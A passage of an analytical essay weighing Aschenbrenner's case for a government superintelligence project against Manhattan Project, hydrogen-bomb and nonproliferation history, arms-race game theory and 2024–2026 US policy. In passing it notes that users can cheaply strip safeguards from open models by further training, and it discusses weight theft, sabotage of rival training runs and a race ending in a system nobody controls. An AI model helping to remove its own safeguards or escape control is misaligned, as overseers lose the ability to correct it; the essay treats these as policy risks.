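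His other departure is on oversight. He writes that Congress and "even the Vice President" didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of its successor. Harry Truman, who was vice president for less than three months, didn't know. But his predecessor, Henry Wallace, was briefed on uranium research in July 1941 and belonged to Roosevelt's circle of six. A few members of Congress also eventually learned the secret, so that they could approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. Roosevelt decided who knew, which is a better argument for Senate confirmation than Aschenbrenner's.

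Apart from security, Aschenbrenner's main argument for state control concerns who would command superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and he doesn't want a company's chief executive to control it, just as he wouldn't want Elon Musk to control the nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government. He writes that AI laboratories' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The argument is serious, but the Manhattan Project is an awkward example to support it, because wartime secrecy kept the bomb away from most of the usual restraints on government.

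### The cost comparison

Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the whole bomb programme at about $30 billion in modern money. The figures differ because Martin and Halina adjust the total of $2 billion for inflation, whereas Aschenbrenner applies the peak year's share of GDP to today's much larger economy. Share of GDP is the better measure of a country's effort. Aschenbrenner expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be about 3 percent of GDP, several times the bomb programme's peak share.

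Companies have already reached the scale of the bomb programme without a government project. The New Atlantis compares the $100 billion with the yearly investment pledged to Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. This weakens the forecast somewhat, because Washington has one less reason to take over when AI companies can raise the money themselves. In 1942 only the government would have paid for Oak Ridge and Hanford.

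### Is the Manhattan Project the right model?

In 2019, five years before Aschenbrenner, Martin and Halina wrote about earlier calls for a crash programme in AI. They argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of unusual conditions, none of which they found in AI. Physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project began, and a working bomb would be easy to recognise. Refugees from Europe had helped to concentrate the world's experts in the United States. The state supplied almost unlimited money, and the people involved were terrified of Hitler.

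Their point about money is out of date. Aschenbrenner has at least a partial answer to the first two points. He relies on trendlines instead of a theory of intelligence, and his target is fairly definite: an AI that can do the job of an AI researcher. He thinks China will provide the fear. The point about experts is harder to answer, because the people who would staff The Project work for rival companies. War and conscription put the physicists to work on one goal, whereas he is counting on a voluntary merger.

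Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, which private firms built piecemeal and governments regulated later. A reply to Aschenbrenner written the month after he published makes a similar comparison. The writer accepts that AI will advance as fast as Aschenbrenner says and will matter enormously in war, but denies that a government takeover follows. Electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet are essential to modern armies, yet the state mostly buys them. It keeps the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leaves the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because governments oversee nearly all of the chain. The writer adds that Aschenbrenner's own idea of "unhobbling" makes AI look more like electricity. If a raw model needs tools and context before it is useful, the military can guard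 those and buy the model.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of this. He grants that AGI will have civilian uses, as nuclear technology did, but classes it as "more like nukes than the internet" because he expects superintelligence to overturn the military balance of power. He argues separately that a thief who took the weights would have the superintelligence itself. The disagreement is therefore about how much work remains once someone has the model. The trend since 2024 favours Aschenbrenner, since models now carry out long tasks with fairly generic tools, which a thief could supply. This supports guarding the weights, but a government can impose strict security on a private contractor without merging it with its competitors. The reply is more convincing against a single national project than against the looser contractor model that Aschenbrenner also allows.

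Wellerstein's 2013 essay, which was not about AI, objected to the fashion for demanding a "new Manhattan Project" for everything from cancer to cybersecurity, because people forget what the first one was like. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million, and it ended up costing five times that. Secrecy hid the overrun from Congress. It also hid a change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about this change, but nobody in power took them seriously. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies infiltrated the project.

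Senate confirmation would address only part of this. Aschenbrenner replies more broadly that a government project might well be incompetent, but that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse. Wellerstein allows one exception, for a threat as grave as the feared Nazi bomb. Aschenbrenner thinks AI in Chinese hands would be such a threat, so the two might not disagree in principle.

An essay addressed to AI researchers in 2022, two years before Aschenbrenner's, draws the opposite lesson from Szilard's career. Szilard and his friends believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany had no serious bomb programme and in 1942 decided against one. By pressing for an American bomb, the essay argues, they brought nuclear weapons into the world perhaps a decade early. It finds the same error in the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range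 missiles. New intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four and the United States about forty. The essay advises AI researchers to make sure that there is a race before joining it. Einstein came to a similar view of his letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail.

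This is a fair warning, but it puts too much weight on Szilard. If Wellerstein is right that the decisive push came from Britain, Szilard's silence would have changed the timetable little. The British scientists were also worried about Germany, but the MAUD Committee wrote that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no nation would want to be without so decisive a weapon. A government that reasons this way needs only the possibility of a rival programme to go ahead. That supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that Washington will act, but it doesn't show that acting would be right.

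### What the government has done since 2024

The Manhattan Project comparison soon reached Washington. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which is close to Aschenbrenner's contractor model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such a project, credits him with bringing the idea into the mainstream after years of discussion in Silicon Valley. The commission can only advise Congress, which has not created the programme.

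The Energy Department, which inherited the wartime laboratories, called AI the next Manhattan Project in 2025. That November, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order requires the department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training AI models and speeding up research. Leading AI companies agreed to take part. Genesis resembles The Project in its rhetoric and partnership between government and industry, but it aims to apply AI to science. The government doesn't direct the building of AGI under Genesis, and the companies remain separate competitors.

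Government controls went further in 2026. In June an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis published in October called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

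These measures support Aschenbrenner's claim that Washington would not leave the most powerful models entirely to private companies, and they came at about the time he expected. But they control the release of models that companies have already built with their own money and staff. Aschenbrenner considered regulation as an alternative to The Project and rejected it as too slow for an intelligence explosion, but the government has so far chosen regulation.

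Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2028. The forecast will be hard to judge even then, because at one point he says only that the national security state will get "very heavily involved" in some form. The events of 2026 might already meet that standard. He also predicted, more specifically, a merged laboratory, a core team at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress, none of which had happened by December 2026.

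## The hydrogen bomb, the arms race and nonproliferation

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge mainly because he expects superintelligence to follow AGI, a step he compares to the one from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. In 1945 hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of bombs on Tokyo, and later that year one atomic bomb did comparable damage to Hiroshima. Seven years later, Aschenbrenner writes, the hydrogen bomb "multiplied yields a thousand-fold once again", so that one weapon had more explosive power than all the bombs of the Second World War. He calls the atomic bomb "a more efficient bombing campaign" and the hydrogen bomb "a country-annihilating device".

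### The thousandfold claim

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and uses an atomic bomb to set the fusion off. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15 kilotons (15,000 tons) of TNT. The first full-scale hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in November 1952 under the code name Mike, yielded 10.4 megatons:

10,400 kilotons / 15 kilotons ≈ 690

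The Castle Bravo test of 1954 reached 15 megatons, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Aschenbrenner's figure is therefore right for 1954 but somewhat high for 1952, the year he cites. His comparison with the Second World War holds for both tests, since all the bombs of that war add up to roughly three megatons. However, the 1952 device, Mike, ran on liquefied hydrogen and weighed more than 70 tonnes, so it was not yet a usable weapon. Bravo used a solid fuel that suited bombs an aircraft could carry.

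Comparing yields also overstates the difference in destruction. The radius within which a blast flattens buildings grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. A bomb with a thousand times the yield flattens about a hundred times the area. That is still enough to destroy a whole metropolitan region rather than a city centre, so Aschenbrenner is right that the second step mattered about as much as the first.

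In a footnote, Aschenbrenner blames much of the Cold War's perversity on planners who replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without rethinking their war plans. Governments could make the same mistake by keeping rules written for AGI in place for superintelligence. The Bravo test is a second warning. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the bomb's designers expected six megatons because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. Aschenbrenner wants spare time during the intelligence explosion to deal with surprises like this.

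The history of the hydrogen bomb can't show that the step from AGI to superintelligence will be quick, because people had to design the hydrogen bomb themselves. Teller had been thinking about a fusion weapon since 1942. Calculations in 1950 showed that his original design would probably fail, and the project recovered only when he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to design its own successor, and he bases this on his estimates of automated research.

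Nuclear yields also stopped growing. The Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, and nobody has built a larger one, because more accurate missiles made such weapons pointless. In *AI and the A-bomb*, a general critique of the nuclear analogy, Klyman and Piliero (2024) say one difference is that AI's advantages don't plateau. If they are right, superintelligence could be a bigger step than the hydrogen bomb was, but the evidence for that has to come from AI rather than nuclear history.

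### Breakout and the two-year lead

The Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike. That lead did not let the United States dictate terms to Moscow. Aschenbrenner expects far more from a shorter lead in superintelligence. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* he suggests that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, better sensors could find its submarines, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be enough to make this possible.

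Aschenbrenner thinks an arms-control treaty on superintelligence would fail because of the danger of breakout, a sudden dash by one party to gain a decisive lead. In the late Cold War the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, enough to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. If both sides have 5,000 warheads and one secretly builds another 100, its arsenal grows by only 2 percent, but if both have none, the same 100 give it a monopoly. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, since a party that cheated could start a secret crash programme and be unbeatable within months.

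Aschenbrenner's reasoning about warheads is sound, though he dates the cuts slightly early. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished one class of weapon, and the deep reductions in long-range arsenals came in the 1990s. His other example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, supports his argument less well. It limited battleships for fourteen years, partly because nobody can build a battleship quickly or in secret, but navies competed in cruisers instead. A treaty can survive if the other parties notice cheating and respond before the cheater has won. Whether they could do that with superintelligence depends on how long it takes to build a decisive lead and how much of the work inspectors can see.

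In Aschenbrenner's alternative, the democracies first win a lead of about two years, which would let them spend, say, six months on safety in the middle of the intelligence explosion. They would work together under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the bomb. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China and other countries a bargain. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack, and the others would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. In the chapter on The Project, Aschenbrenner models this bargain on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear help; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). He says this is the path America took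 with nuclear weapons and "the only path that's been shown to work".

### How the nuclear bargain came about

The Quebec Agreement worked during the war and collapsed soon afterwards. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb, the clause that Aschenbrenner counts as a check on power. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Given this history, Japan or South Korea would have reason to ask for a treaty approved by the Senate.

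The United States also tried the next stage, a generous offer from a position of strength, and it failed. In June 1946, when only America had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto punishment for violations. America would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

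The arrangements that Aschenbrenner admires came after the monopoly had ended:

| Year | Event | Countries that had tested a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan fails | 1 |
| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes Atoms for Peace | 3 |
| 1957 | IAEA begins work, with the Soviet Union as a founding member | 3 |
| 1968 | NPT opens for signature | 5 |
| 1970 | NPT comes into force | 5 |

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together, although they had been rivals for two decades and each could destroy the other. Neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to get nuclear weapons. The treaty let the five countries that already had them keep them, and asked all others to do without in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament. Two of the five, France and China, did not join until 1992.

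It has done fairly well in that role. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. But sharing the benefits also helped the bomb spread. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

The record is evidence that two rivals of similar strength can agree to keep a weapon from third parties, but not that a leader can get its main rival to give up the race, which is the hardest part of Aschenbrenner's plan. He can reply that America's lead in the 1940s was too weak to be a fair test. In mid-1946 America had about nine bombs, and Stalin could reasonably expect to catch up. A country facing superintelligence might have no such hope. This argument is coherent, but it relies on superintelligence being unlike the bomb,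 so he can't also claim that the nuclear path has already worked.

### Files, chips and uranium

The NPT also depends on the fact that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and possible to count. IAEA inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon and try to detect if that much goes missing. A thief can copy model weights, however, without removing the original. Copies can also be copied again, so no agency could now recall the weights of DeepSeek's R1.

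Klyman and Piliero think the analogy fails here. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, and the United States has agreements with nearly fifty countries on that basis. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist design nerve agents. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open model cheaply by training it a little further. The contrast is real, although India's reactor shows that the line between nuclear power and weapons is less firm than Klyman and Piliero suggest.

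They propose to limit what states do with AI, as the superpowers did in 1972 when they agreed on rules for encounters between their ships. Rules of conduct hold when neither side can gain much from a single violation, so this approach would suit AI-written propaganda, one of their examples, better than a race for superintelligence. They also offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, but it supports Aschenbrenner's argument more than theirs, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

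AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), another general critique, describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number anyone needs. The critique also holds that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes useful gradually, though it concedes that superintelligence might be an exception. Because Aschenbrenner is writing about superintelligence, this last objection barely affects his argument, but the objection about chips does.

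Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each sale and would report every resale. Inspectors would check data centres using tamper-evident cameras, and the chips could lock themselves if they detected that they had crossed a border. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the computing power behind a model correlates with its test scores at over 95 percent, so a group without chips can't do much. Their main targets are terrorists and small hostile states, and such controls seem promising against them.

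Aschenbrenner doubted that chips would be a barrier for China. He estimated in 2024 that Chinese AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He also saw the danger of depending on Taiwan for chips, and asked readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960.

Aschenbrenner's own trendlines make the problem worse. A bomb needs roughly the same few kilograms of plutonium whoever builds it, but if AI methods keep improving at the rate he estimates, a dangerous system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. An intelligence explosion that fitted a decade of such progress into a year would, taken literally, cut the number to one, too few for inspectors to police by counting chips.

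Aschenbrenner argues that the leading country would use superintelligence to enforce the rules of his proposed nonproliferation bargain, including by shutting down rogue projects abroad. That might work, but it would be very different from the nuclear regime. Countries that signed the NPT kept their armies and could leave, as North Korea did in 2003, whereas those that accepted his bargain would have to trust a power they could no longer resist to keep its promise.

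### Would a rival wait for the offer?

A reply to Aschenbrenner from the summer of 2024 objects to the first stage, the race for a lead. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers handled ten threats to humanity, from atomic weapons to climate change. Sears found that they failed when each treated the threat as a contest for national survival, and the Baruch Plan is one of his cases. The reply argues that Aschenbrenner encourages the same failure and could help cause the race he forecasts. To get The Project, he has to persuade Washington that survival depends on beating China, and officials who believe this will not easily agree to slow down later, even with a two-year lead.

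The point about slowing down is good, and Aschenbrenner has no real answer to it beyond hoping for serious leadership. He has a better answer to the rest. If great powers have usually put the nation first, his forecast that they will do so again is reasonable. The clearest success on the list, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, involved chemicals that gave nobody a military advantage. But the reply also contains an argument for a treaty. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept controls while America still held the bomb, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to disarm first.

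Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also answer Aschenbrenner by name and accept his premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They argue that if it could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, in which case America has no reason to race; didn't know about the project, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres; or thought it could still win, which means a close race with no time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because China would have more reason to destroy the technology if it couldn't steal it.

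Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike "will be tremendous", and he intends his bargain partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage. But he would offer it once an American victory was clear, when China would have the most to fear and the least time to act. An earlier offer would be close to the treaty he calls "fanciful". The risk of war may also arise before superintelligence is built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

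Katzke and Futerman think states can escape because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs, read as their text requires, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability p should hold back too if

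10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. On these numbers even poor verification would be enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise look to self-interest as a route to a moratorium.

The result is sensitive to the payoff for holding back alone, which is 0 here. Aschenbrenner thinks a country that does so could be at its rival's mercy for good. If the payoff is −50 instead, a state needs to be about 86 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing the same. Katzke and Futerman believe a race is nearly as disastrous as losing one, since it could end in war or in a system that nobody controls. If they are right, the threshold falls again. Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about how much worse it is to lose a race than to be in one.

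Whether a treaty would work also depends on what inspectors could see. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty could cover AI in general, because military and civilian systems look alike and armies would have to reveal too much. They think a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the very largest data centres. But companies train their best models in commercial data centres that also serve customers. An intelligence explosion could begin in one of these without any new construction for a satellite to photograph, so a treaty would need inspectors inside the buildings.

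Hendrycks and colleagues agree that China would not wait, but they reach a different conclusion. They criticize the Manhattan Project for AI that the US-China commission recommended in 2024, picturing it as a desert compound that would be easy to see from orbit and to attack. They instead propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have destroyed both. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by spying and covert tampering, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking data centres. Burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long. They think this standoff already exists and that governments should stabilize it, for example by agreeing not to fortify their data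 centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

Nuclear history offers a better reply to this than any Aschenbrenner makes. Mutual assured destruction deterred countries from using weapons they already had, whereas sabotage would have to stop a rival from building one, which no great power has ever done to another. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and that Washington considered crippling the Chinese programme in the early 1960s, but both countries got the bomb. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes, but in weaker countries, as with the Stuxnet computer worm and the American bombing of Iran's enrichment sites in 2025.

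Sabotaging a training run would be cheaper and kill fewer people than bombing Soviet reactors, so leaders might be more willing to try it. They would still have to know in time which run to attack, and they might get little warning if it took place in an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff can't last for decades, and they expect the fear of sabotage to push governments towards inspections.
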